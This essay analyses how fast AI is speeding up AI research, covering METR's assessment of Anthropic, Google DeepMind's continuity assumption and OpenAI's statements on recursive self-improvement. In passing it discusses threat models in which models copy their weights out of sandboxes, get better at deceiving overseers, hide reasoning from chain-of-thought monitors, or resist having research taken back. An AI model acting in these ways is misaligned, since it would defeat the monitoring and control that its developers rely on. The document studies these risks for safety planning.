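METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, does this with data that no outsider had seen. A small team had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The team also interviewed about 15 employees and worked closely with two researchers who measure acceleration for Anthropic. In a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too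 sensitive.

METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

If the models used to gain 10 points a year, they would now gain 19. Their yearly gain nearly doubled, but that doesn't mean the models became twice as good. How much the extra 9 points help with real research is a separate question.

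The result also depends on which models go into the calculation and how METR analyses them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report several of the variants:

| Estimate for Anthropic | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, including new unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own estimate on the release of Claude Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 |
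| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The case for a recent speedup depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, though Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Still, the trend changed so recently that there are few data points to support it.

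The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included may mean that rivals sped up less. It may also mean that Anthropic was catching up with them for part of the period, which would raise its own rate of improvement without moving the industry's best models forward as fast.

The baseline is also a problem. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. During that period developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, and that two separate trend lines fitted three of its four measures best. A new training method that people invented can therefore produce an acceleration of about the size METR found, without AI doing much of the research.

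METR also limits its claim to "well-specified tasks". The benchmarks mostly have answers that a program or a grader can check, and METR acknowledges that they could overstate the real improvement. Epoch AI similarly found that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to check.

### How much of it was AI?

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the number highly uncertain. An experiment couldn't settle it because Anthropic has no research department working without Claude to use as a comparison. METR could only look for other causes and check whether the acceleration they left unexplained was consistent with what staff said about AI.

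METR is most confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, because it had the company's figures for training compute. Computing power can keep driving progress without explaining why progress has sped up. If a company doubles its training compute every six months, both before and after October 2025, computing power contributes about the same amount of progress each year.

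To assess the effect of hiring, METR had headcount figures and information on which employees had contributed to which advances. These can show whether a company has many more researchers than before or owes its progress to a few new ones. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI and the rest to other causes, which it thinks mattered more in late 2025. It also says that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but this is weak support because METR distrusts the surveys.

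An increase from 1 to 1.9 is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so by this estimate AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If half of the earlier progress came from computing power, AI must now be making better methods arrive about 2.4 times as fast as before. That would put staff reports of getting three or four times as much done closer to METR's finding than they first appear.

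Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi takes METR to imply that its full case is stronger than the public one, which may be true. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So the redactions are a reason to be more uncertain about the estimate, but not clearly a reason to raise it.

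METR has some independence from Anthropic. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It could also say publicly that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it.

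### Anthropic's lower estimate

On 22 September 2026, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The company found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Zvi, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

METR's finding of "around twice" is closer to Anthropic's "no doubling" than it first appears. Anthropic's statement is about whether AI alone has caused a lasting doubling, and on METR's figures the part of the acceleration that AI caused is about 1.7 times. METR's estimate of around twice covers all causes, and it includes models newer than those behind the company's recent public estimates. Its statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes both a modest speed-up and a doubling.

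METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private version and other internal data, and wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

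Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and judges from the public report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Investors may reward Anthropic for a high estimate of its research speed, but the company's safety rules give it a reason to prefer a low one.

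### Does the finding apply to other companies?

METR studied only Anthropic. OpenAI has published one comparable figure. On its internal version of Epoch AI's index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, for the period since late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only about 17% higher, although its agents' working time per researcher had grown elevenfold.

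The comparison with METR's 1.9 is not quite fair, because Epoch AI's period begins later than METR's baseline. Reasoning models had already begun to raise the trend by then, so we should expect a smaller increase. But Epoch AI's figure shows that agents can do much more work without a matching rise in the measured pace of progress. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end speed-up.

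Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks can measure research ability. He argues that benchmark designers need tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of what makes real work difficult. He compares forecasts from such benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend and the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

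OpenAI's success rates support his claim about the size of the gap. In October, its agents completed slightly under half of two- to four-hour tasks without help. On METR's benchmark months earlier, the task length at which a Claude model succeeded about half the time was at least 16 hours. That difference is too large to ignore, even though the companies' models differ and a messy internal request is not the same as a self-contained test.

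Naam's evidence does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. He uses little if any Anthropic data, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, which is fast, even if the tasks are shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on tasks with clear answers while the rest of research speeds up much less. In that case, how soon the next model arrives depends on how much of the work to build it has clear answers.

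## How does Google DeepMind combine gradual progress with a runaway feedback loop?

Google DeepMind's approach to safety allows for a much larger speed-up than the one METR found at Anthropic. In their April 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues assume that automated research could set off a runaway feedback loop and that general AI capabilities will not jump. They explain how both could be true in more detail than either of the other two developers has. They measure jumps against inputs that include research effort, and the loop would work by increasing that effort.

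### The case for a runaway loop

Shah and colleagues borrow the terms "foom" and "fizzle" from work by Erdil and colleagues on growth models. Suppose AI systems make AI software 10% better. In a foom, the research those systems produce then rises by more than 10%, so the next improvement comes sooner and progress accelerates. In a fizzle, it rises by less than 10% and progress slows. Shah and colleagues claim only that a foom is plausible enough to plan for.

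The forecasts Google DeepMind cites vary widely. Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs of a coming acceleration and concluded that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.9% to US output over ten years. But Davidson's model gave a median of three years for AI to go from automating 20% of human cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill thought it more likely than not that AI would produce at least a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

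Much of this evidence is about the whole economy, where people have to build factories and power stations before growth can accelerate. It is less informative about whether a few companies can speed up their own software research, and estimates of the returns to that research are inconclusive. Still, a developer can prepare for the loop without thinking it likely, and 20% is a high probability for something that could leave very little time to react. Shah and colleagues therefore favour safeguards that a company could put in place at short notice, and expect AI systems to take on more of the safety work as research speeds up.

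### Why a fast loop need not be a jump

By approximate continuity, Shah and colleagues mean that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. If C is capability, x is inputs and t is calendar time, then

dC/dt = (dC/dx) · (dx/dt)

The pace of progress that people experience (dC/dt) is the capability gained per unit of input (dC/dx) multiplied by the rate at which inputs grow (dx/dt). Approximate continuity rules out sudden jumps in capability as inputs increase, and keeps dC/dx from rising sharply, but it doesn't limit how fast inputs grow.

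Automated research raises dx/dt, the rate at which research inputs increase over time. Shah and colleagues see AI that matches experts at machine-learning research as an especially important threshold, because it could help improve itself. They think there is a significant chance that capabilities would then make a large jump in calendar time. Because a surge in research effort would cause this jump, it would disappear on a plot of capability against inputs, as it did in the invented series of seven models.

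In the paper's ninth footnote, Shah and colleagues say they would also count sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, but only if capability accelerates relative to inputs. If successive doublings of inputs raised a capability score by 10, 20, 40 and then 80 points, the footnote could apply even if the models came out a year apart. It would not apply if every doubling added 10 points, even if inputs doubled every day.

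Shah and colleagues word the assumption slightly differently in the paper's summary, where they expect no large jumps "given relatively gradual increases in the inputs". Once AI systems do the research, inputs may no longer rise gradually, and the summary's version would then not apply. The fuller version in the body of the paper would still hold, but it doesn't guarantee small steps from one model to the next. If research effort and other inputs grow 16-fold between two models, a steady gain of 10 points per doubling adds up to 40 points. A developer that wants to learn from each step has to test its systems after each small rise in inputs, however little time has passed.

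Assuming gradual progress lets developers prepare for specific capabilities by extrapolating trends. Shah and colleagues give the example of strengthening the isolated environments in which AI systems run before those systems become able to copy their own weights out. They also expect that users may discover abilities in a released model that its developer missed. Those discoveries come late if a company first uses the model internally for months. In a fast loop, a model could help build its successor before the public had tried it.

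### Which surprises are tolerable?

Shah and colleagues do not need progress to be perfectly predictable. They can accept a sudden improvement if it is not so large that the model goes from complete inability to reliable success at a task in one step. Surprises must also be rare enough for the company to handle with reasonable resources, because it can't keep launching emergency projects. And each surprise must be confined to a narrow capability, because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still be too weak elsewhere to complete the complex plans that most worry the authors.

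The requirement that surprises be narrow protects least against the feedback loop. Suppose a model suddenly became much better at machine-learning research and at nothing else. Its other weaknesses might prevent it from running a cyberattack, but it could help its developer remove those weaknesses from the next model. A jump in research skill could therefore speed up progress in all the other skills.

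The paper also gives no figures for "too large" or "too frequent". In discussing sudden gains on individual tasks, it treats a leap from chance to above 90% accuracy as the kind that would let the most concerning risks take a developer by surprise. That gives some idea of what "too large" means, but a developer couldn't use it to decide whether the assumption had failed.

### Checks that come closer together

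If testing takes people months, it is hard to see how they could keep up with capabilities that double in weeks. The podcast host Filan raised this problem with Albanie in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, shortly after the paper's release in April 2025. Albanie had worked mostly on the paper's assumptions.

Albanie answered that the developer would measure its models' research abilities very carefully and keep estimating how much further progress its safeguards could handle. As research accelerated, the tests and fixes needed before each new stage would come more often. If the developer could not complete them, it would have to stop.

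In an example Filan suggested, the company has safeguards that it expects to work until research input has doubled, and staff begin work on the next stage's safeguards once input reaches 1.3 times its starting level. At steady exponential growth, the rise from 1.3 to 2 times takes about 62% of a doubling time. That gives staff a little over seven months to finish the new safeguards if research input doubles once a year, but less than three weeks if it doubles once a month.

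Filan asked what would happen if the milestones came every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work in that case. He also thought it "highly plausible" that development would stall because nobody could make a strong enough argument that it was safe to continue.

So the approach stays safe under extreme acceleration only if the company is prepared to stop. Albanie said that a halt was not a basic principle of the plan, but would follow if the company had no adequate safeguard for the next stage. That is a sensible reason to stop, but it doesn't settle who would decide, or whether they would stop while a competitor carried on. Google DeepMind's formal rules are in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Framework.

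Albanie's answer also requires measurements that developers don't yet make well. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data and still could say only that progress had become about twice as fast, with 1.3 or 3 times also possible. METR was estimating the pace of progress, not research input, but the same uncertainty about input would be serious in Filan's example. Staff would just be starting on the next safeguards if input were 1.3 times its earlier level, but at 3 times they would already be beyond the range in which they expected the old safeguards to work.

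### How strong is the evidence against jumps?

Shah and colleagues call the evidence for approximate continuity "relatively robust". They argue that large jumps are rare in technology generally, that broad measures of AI capability have risen smoothly, and that sudden gains on particular tasks are rare and partly an effect of how researchers measure them. They also find no specific argument for a future jump convincing.

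#### Jumps in other technologies

When thousands of researchers try to improve something, they usually split the work into many smaller problems. If they need to solve all of them to make progress, a breakthrough on one still leaves them limited by the others. If progress on one problem can substitute for progress on another, good and bad luck across the problems tends to average out.

Suppose a hundred lines of research contribute equally to overall progress, and each varies by the same amount from year to year. If they vary independently, the average varies only a tenth as much as any one of them. But if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average varies about 70% as much as a single line, so averaging smooths progress much less. Automated research could create such correlation, because one better model could speed up all hundred lines at once. Shah and colleagues would count this as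 a rise in research effort, but the developer would still face the simultaneous speedup.

Historical evidence supports Google DeepMind's claim about base rates. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that single advances equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate seem rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished its investigation.

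AI Impacts measures the jumps in these cases by how many calendar years of progress they represent. That is reasonable for most technologies, where research effort grows slowly, but we can learn little from history about what happens when research effort surges. AI Impacts also leaves out cases where a quantity rises from zero, because any such step would count as infinitely many years of progress. The first AI system to run a research project alone, or to deceive its overseers successfully, might be a step of this kind.

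Shah and colleagues accept that a radically new training method could produce a sudden improvement, though they think this is unlikely. Reasoning models are a recent example of a new method changing the pace of progress. But their faster improvement isn't evidence of a leap relative to inputs, because developers were also using more computing power for the new method.

#### Broad measures of capability

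A jump across many tasks would be much harder to handle than a jump on one, so Shah and colleagues look at scores that combine many tests. In one study they cite, researchers could predict such scores for a model with ten times the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power to predict the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point. A third study compared models from many developers and found that one common factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power increased 100,000-fold.

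This is good evidence that more computing power does not usually cause sudden leaps in general ability. The 20-point error is a concern, though, because a developer that expects a score of 40% and gets 60% may need safeguards it hasn't built. The studies also provide little evidence about research effort, the input that automation would increase most. Nobody has been able to observe whether capability rises smoothly when AI research effort grows a hundredfold.

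#### Sudden gains on single tasks

On some tasks, models do little better than chance until they reach a certain size and then improve abruptly, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues found that most reported cases involved gains of less than 50 percentage points, and that very few models had gone from chance to above 90% in one step. The exceptions included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because language models tended to get it wrong. Both gains came with an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more, so testing intermediate models might have revealed a smoother rise.

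The scoring method can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten pieces of text, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each piece right. If that chance rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Researchers who count only fully correct answers therefore see a much sharper improvement than those who score each piece.

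Shah and colleagues are right not to dismiss every jump on this basis. They note that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about, and that researchers may find a smoother score only after a jump has surprised them.

The arithmetic also applies to dangerous plans. If a plan has 100 steps and all of them must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 97% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the plan from about 5% to 90%. Shah and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the harms they worry about most require complex plans and hence reliable performance. But in long plans, a small, smooth gain in reliability can abruptly raise the chance of success. A developer could anticipate this by measuring the individual steps, provided it knew which steps mattered.

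#### Thresholds

Shah and colleagues think the most persuasive argument for future jumps is that some level of ability might unlock many others at once. For instance, a model might become coherent enough to follow a line of reasoning for days. They compare this with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering. The technique helps only models above a certain size, but average performance with it still improves smoothly as models grow. They add that other technologies also have thresholds, yet jumps in those technologies are rare.

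That last step relies on the historical base rate again, so it adds little independent support. In *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the paper's assumptions but thinks approximate continuity is unsafe to assume, because threshold effects are likely to matter a great deal. A model's capabilities could grow gradually while its behaviour changed abruptly, because a new strategy had become worth trying. For example, a slight improvement at deception might take a model from probably being caught to probably succeeding.

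Smooth growth in capability therefore doesn't show that risk will grow smoothly. Shah and colleagues can conclude that testing today's models will reveal how future models will behave only if approximate continuity holds and models show signs of a bad strategy before it starts to work.

### Smooth and sudden progress in 2026

Benchmark results since the paper came out fit both views. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 150 in August 2025, set by GPT-5. It reached 167 in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

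Progress was much more abrupt on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, less than six months after the release, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra had scored 62.7%.

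On this standard set-up, the results do not clearly break the limits in Shah and colleagues' paper. The best score rose in two large steps of about 30 points each, and a system that fails more than a third of the time isn't reliable. The index's much steadier rise suggests that the sudden gain was smaller on some tasks. But the puzzles are meant to test how well a system copes with something new, so a large improvement on them is harder to dismiss as a narrow skill.

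On the same day, the same Astra model scored 99.9% with a different set-up, which used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information available to the model. Shah and colleagues had warned that improving the software around a model could cause such jumps, and that many academic studies of emergence may miss them because they keep that software fixed. A developer can decide when to introduce its own improvements, but if outsiders discover one that works on a model already in use, people everywhere could suddenly gain capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

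None of these results directly tests approximate continuity, because they all compare scores with dates rather than with inputs. To tell whether Astra jumped relative to inputs, an outsider would need to know how much computing power, data and research effort went into it compared with earlier models. The ARC-AGI-3 gain could be on trend if inputs surged during the summer, but it would look more like a jump if they rose only a little.

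### Could anything refute the assumption?

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows why this is difficult. METR attributed most of the acceleration there to AI. Under the paper's definition, this acceleration is not a jump, because AI had increased the research effort. But if investigators infer the size of that increase from the size of the acceleration, any acceleration would fit the assumption.

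In the growth model that Shah and colleagues use, research input in the fully automated case is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software. The model also treats efficiency as progress, so an improvement in software is both an output of past research and an input to future research. This is a reasonable way to model a feedback loop, but this measure of research effort can't be used to check for jumps in progress because it already includes the progress it is meant to explain.

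A developer could avoid this by deciding how to count research effort before seeing the results. It might record how many hours its agents worked, how much computing power they used, and how well they did on a fixed set of research tasks. Suppose capability had been rising by 10 points for each doubling of inputs, and then rose by 40 points in three months. On that trend, inputs should have grown 16-fold. If the company's records showed inputs had only tripled, the assumption would have failed.

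Even then, the answer could depend on how the developer counts agent work. At OpenAI, agents' working time per researcher grew enormously while measured progress sped up only a little. Counting every hour of agent work equally would show much less progress per hour than before, while counting only useful work might show no change. The assumption is testable only if the developer chooses between these measures in advance.

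The assumption would fail more clearly if a few researchers, with little extra computing power or AI help, had one idea that produced a large gain in general ability, because a surge in inputs could not plausibly explain the gain. Shah and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not rule it out. The assumption could therefore be shown to be wrong, but it is much easier to test while people do most of the research than after AI systems have taken it over.

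A commenter on the forum essay *Continuity Assumptions* argued that events can look continuous or discontinuous depending on the timescale, the information available and the observer's technical expertise. The commenter suggested asking whether AI's competence will surprise us instead of whether progress is continuous. That question is more useful for safety, because an unexpected capability leaves a developer unprepared even if later analysis shows it was on trend.

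Mowshowitz similarly said that the steps to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had looked like relatively sudden jumps from the outside. A commenter who was evidently one of the paper's authors replied beneath his review that these steps were "firmly within our definition of continuity" and that the approach should handle larger ones. The commenter suggested that users might see a big jump at a release even if the developer had watched the capability grow gradually, but acknowledged that continuous progress could be very fast and that the authors might be wrong about jumps.

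This partly answers Mowshowitz's question about how large an advance would have to be to break the assumption. The advance would have to be larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the reply includes no upper limit. The developer's better view of its own models also doesn't help governments or users, who have to respond to what the company releases.

Mowshowitz thinks Google can plan mainly for continuous progress, as long as it also has a plan for a sudden leap. He wants the company to decide in advance who could raise the alarm and what would happen next, because it would be under strong pressure to carry on at the time. This demand is reasonable even if the paper's evidence is convincing. Another commenter on his review thought some form of the continuity assumption was reasonably likely to hold, but not likely enough to be part of an argument that a system is safe.

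It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has formally revised the assumption since April 2025. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author and the company's head of AGI alignment and safety, still described progress as steady in a later interview. In the transcript, *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he stressed that he spoke only for himself. His interviewer, Wiblin, said Shah based his view of progress on work with Epoch AI that combined benchmark scores since 2020 into a single measure of capability. Shah also expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, which would mean years between the first automation and a full explosion.

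This forecast is more reassuring than the paper, which sets no limit on how fast progress might be in calendar time. If the loop took years to develop, people could do many rounds of the checks that Albanie described before AI systems had to take over the checking. But high costs may not hold developers back for long, given how much agent time OpenAI already gives each of its researchers.

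## Does OpenAI treat self-improving AI as gradual or as a break?

Google DeepMind calls progress gradual when capability rises smoothly with the inputs used to develop a model. OpenAI's idea of gradual progress is looser and mostly about how a developer learns. The company deploys a system, sees what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next one. If AI systems help build their successors, the next system may be ready before the company has learned much from the last.

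### Learning from each system

*How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 company post, is OpenAI's main statement of the gradual view. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came suddenly, developers could only prepare by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it held back its GPT-2 language model. If it comes gradually, they can learn how to handle each system from the one before, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

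OpenAI's older post *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended a gradual transition because it would give people and institutions time to adapt. In 2025, the company instead described gradual progress as the way AI was actually developing.

Like any trial and error, iterative deployment works only if lessons from one system carry over to the next and the company has time to learn them. OpenAI called lessons from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It did not discuss how much time the learning takes or mention recursive self-improvement, but it said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

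Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the post, according to Fortune (2025). He thought the post tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI has since changed some of the wording. In the original, which Zvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the caution that comes from expecting a sudden AGI "disproportionate" to the apparent power of current systems. It now calls this caution "outsized" and says that safety lessons come from it in a world where AGI arrives suddenly.

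The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, objected to the idea of learning along the way. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. The objection is stronger for recursive self-improvement than for chatbots, because a company can withdraw a chatbot that behaves badly but may not be able to take research back from AI systems that have learned to resist.

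### What the company has since said about RSI

Eight months later, in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI treated RSI as a special case. It wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of RSI. This suggests that OpenAI was unsure whether its usual practice of releasing models and then fixing problems would be enough at that stage.

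OpenAI also described two schools of thought about AI. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and people have time to adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen, and ordinary regulation can't do much about it. OpenAI placed the AI of that time roughly in the first school but did not say which would describe future systems. It expected AI to soon handle tasks that take people days or weeks, and said it did not know how to think about AI that could do tasks that would take a person centuries.

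In December 2025 OpenAI opened a blog for its alignment research with a short post, *Hello World*. *Hello World* describes research on how to safely develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, "in particular" AI capable of RSI, and repeats the November passage about slowing down in a footnote. So OpenAI was preparing to build the same systems that might be a reason to slow down as they get closer. The preparation extends beyond its safety staff. A job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes a dedicated team that builds AI systems to speed up and "ultimately conduct" the company's research.

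OpenAI has not used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) consistently. In June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a company policy paper addressed to American lawmakers, described RSI as AI development that AI itself accelerates and reported "early signs" of it in existing systems. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a signed post that also sets out the company's policy positions. He described AI agents doing research tasks that would take skilled people several days, but wrote that this was not RSI. He added that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely.

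Lehane's promise depends on his stricter definition of RSI, in which AI works alone from one generation to the next. Under that definition, OpenAI can automate a great deal of research and still stop before RSI begins. If RSI included any acceleration by AI, OpenAI would already have started it and could no longer keep the promise. Even the stricter definition is hard to apply when the change is gradual. For example, people might make 40% of the important research decisions one year, 10% the next and 1% the year after. OpenAI has published no test for deciding in which of those years it would have crossed the line.

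In "Research acceleration", the unsigned post of 6 September, OpenAI said it did not yet know a safe way to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI". (An aligned AI acts as people intend.) The company also said that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities, and that rapid RSI was not necessarily something to pursue. It wanted that choice to depend on whether people could keep control and on informed democratic decisions.

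The admission is compatible with the gradual view, since a company that learns from each system will not know everything in advance. But by saying "all the way", OpenAI is admitting that it does not know how to get from its supervised automated researcher to AI that improves itself without people. It is still building that researcher, which it describes as a means of making iterative improvements.

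### RSI as more scaling

OpenAI's chief scientist makes the best argument that self-improvement would continue the existing series of systems, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), a signed essay published on the same day as the company's post. Pachocki writes that around 2017, OpenAI concluded from several research projects that AI improves consistently with more computing power. New algorithms also helped, but he sees them largely as discoveries made along the way, because researchers with more computing power tend to find more of them.

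He then applies this to automated research, which he calls "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". A developer normally uses extra computing power to train a larger model. With automated research, it can also use that power to run AI systems that look for better training methods. Either way, the developer uses computing power to get a more intelligent system. Pachocki expects AI to improve the computing hardware as well.

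Pachocki has a "strong expectation", based on internal results he does not describe, that the current speed of progress could be sustained into RSI. He thinks that if AI development continues on its present path, further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" are likely within a few years, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. OpenAI's company post from the same day does not forecast such jumps.

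The "jumps" he describes could fit the gradual view, even though the word suggests a break, because he is comparing the next few years with roughly the last three, since OpenAI's first promising results with reasoning models in mid-2023. Suppose its models gained 30 points on some scale of capability in those three years. Another 30 points in the next three would be a jump of equal magnitude in his sense, but the pace would stay the same. A gain of 60 would double the average pace. His wording covers both cases, so we can't tell from it whether he expects progress to speed up.

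His argument from scaling also provides little evidence about the step between one model and the next. He observes a steady relationship between computing power and intelligence over several years, and many things a developer would want to prepare for can happen in that time. He also acknowledges that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

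Automated research could add to those surprises. If a developer wants to take a small step by ordinary scaling, it can train the next model with twice the computing power instead of ten times as much. If it gives the extra computing power to automated researchers, it doesn't know in advance whether they will find a method that makes training 10% more efficient or five times more efficient. It could still test each new method on small models first and hold back those with large effects. Scaling through automated research can therefore be gradual, but only if the developer takes steps like these.

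### People in the loop

OpenAI's main answer is that people will remain involved. In its September post, the company wrote that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Lehane wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safer and easier to control. Pachocki thinks the core challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". On this account, recursive self-improvement would be a long series of systems, with a human decision before each new one, much as the 2025 post envisaged.

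Pachocki also argues for going step by step on grounds that work as a reply to MIRI. He points out that OpenAI's concrete progress on safety has mostly come together with general progress in AI. For example, researchers could only begin to monitor a model's written chain of thought once they had models that reasoned this way. If the same is true of future safety methods, researchers who wait for a complete solution could be waiting for something they can only find by building the next system.

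But the same example shows how lessons can become less useful as models change. OpenAI avoided training its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on its chain of thought, so that the model would have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. These models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

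The decline has been gradual and OpenAI noticed it, as should happen on the gradual view. But noticing it is only part of an oversight cycle, and OpenAI does not yet have a replacement it trusts. Pachocki is hopeful about combining this kind of monitoring with tools that read a model's internal activity. Meanwhile, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. If OpenAI lets that happen, progress will stay gradual relative to oversight, because the company will wait until it has confidence in its monitoring. If it carries on without that confidence, people will still make the decisions between one model and the next, but with less information.

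OpenAI can describe the path to RSI as gradual, with people involved at every step, but full RSI would end that involvement, and the company says it does not know how to achieve full RSI safely. OpenAI's statements are most consistent if it sees the approach to RSI as gradual and the final handover as a break, although it does not say so in any company document.

### Danger before deployment

The 2025 post assumes that much of the learning happens once people use a system. But with automated research, a model can be useful to its developer, and dangerous, before anyone outside has seen it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described early versions of the model as already exceptionally capable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes this description and reports OpenAI's claim that the model had helped to engineer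 itself. The model had therefore affected its own development before OpenAI could learn anything from the public's use of it.

OpenAI has tried to solve this by counting internal use as deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on its own for long periods. The company gave staff limited access to the model and found failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It then paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

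This is a convincing example of learning by use. OpenAI found the problem in a small deployment and fixed it before a large one. This is also consistent with the 2025 post, in which OpenAI said it might restrict risky models to constrained environments or trusted users. But iterative deployment was also supposed to give society time to adapt, and society can't adapt to a model that only OpenAI's employees are using. If AI speeds up AI research enough, several generations of models could pass while only employees are using them.

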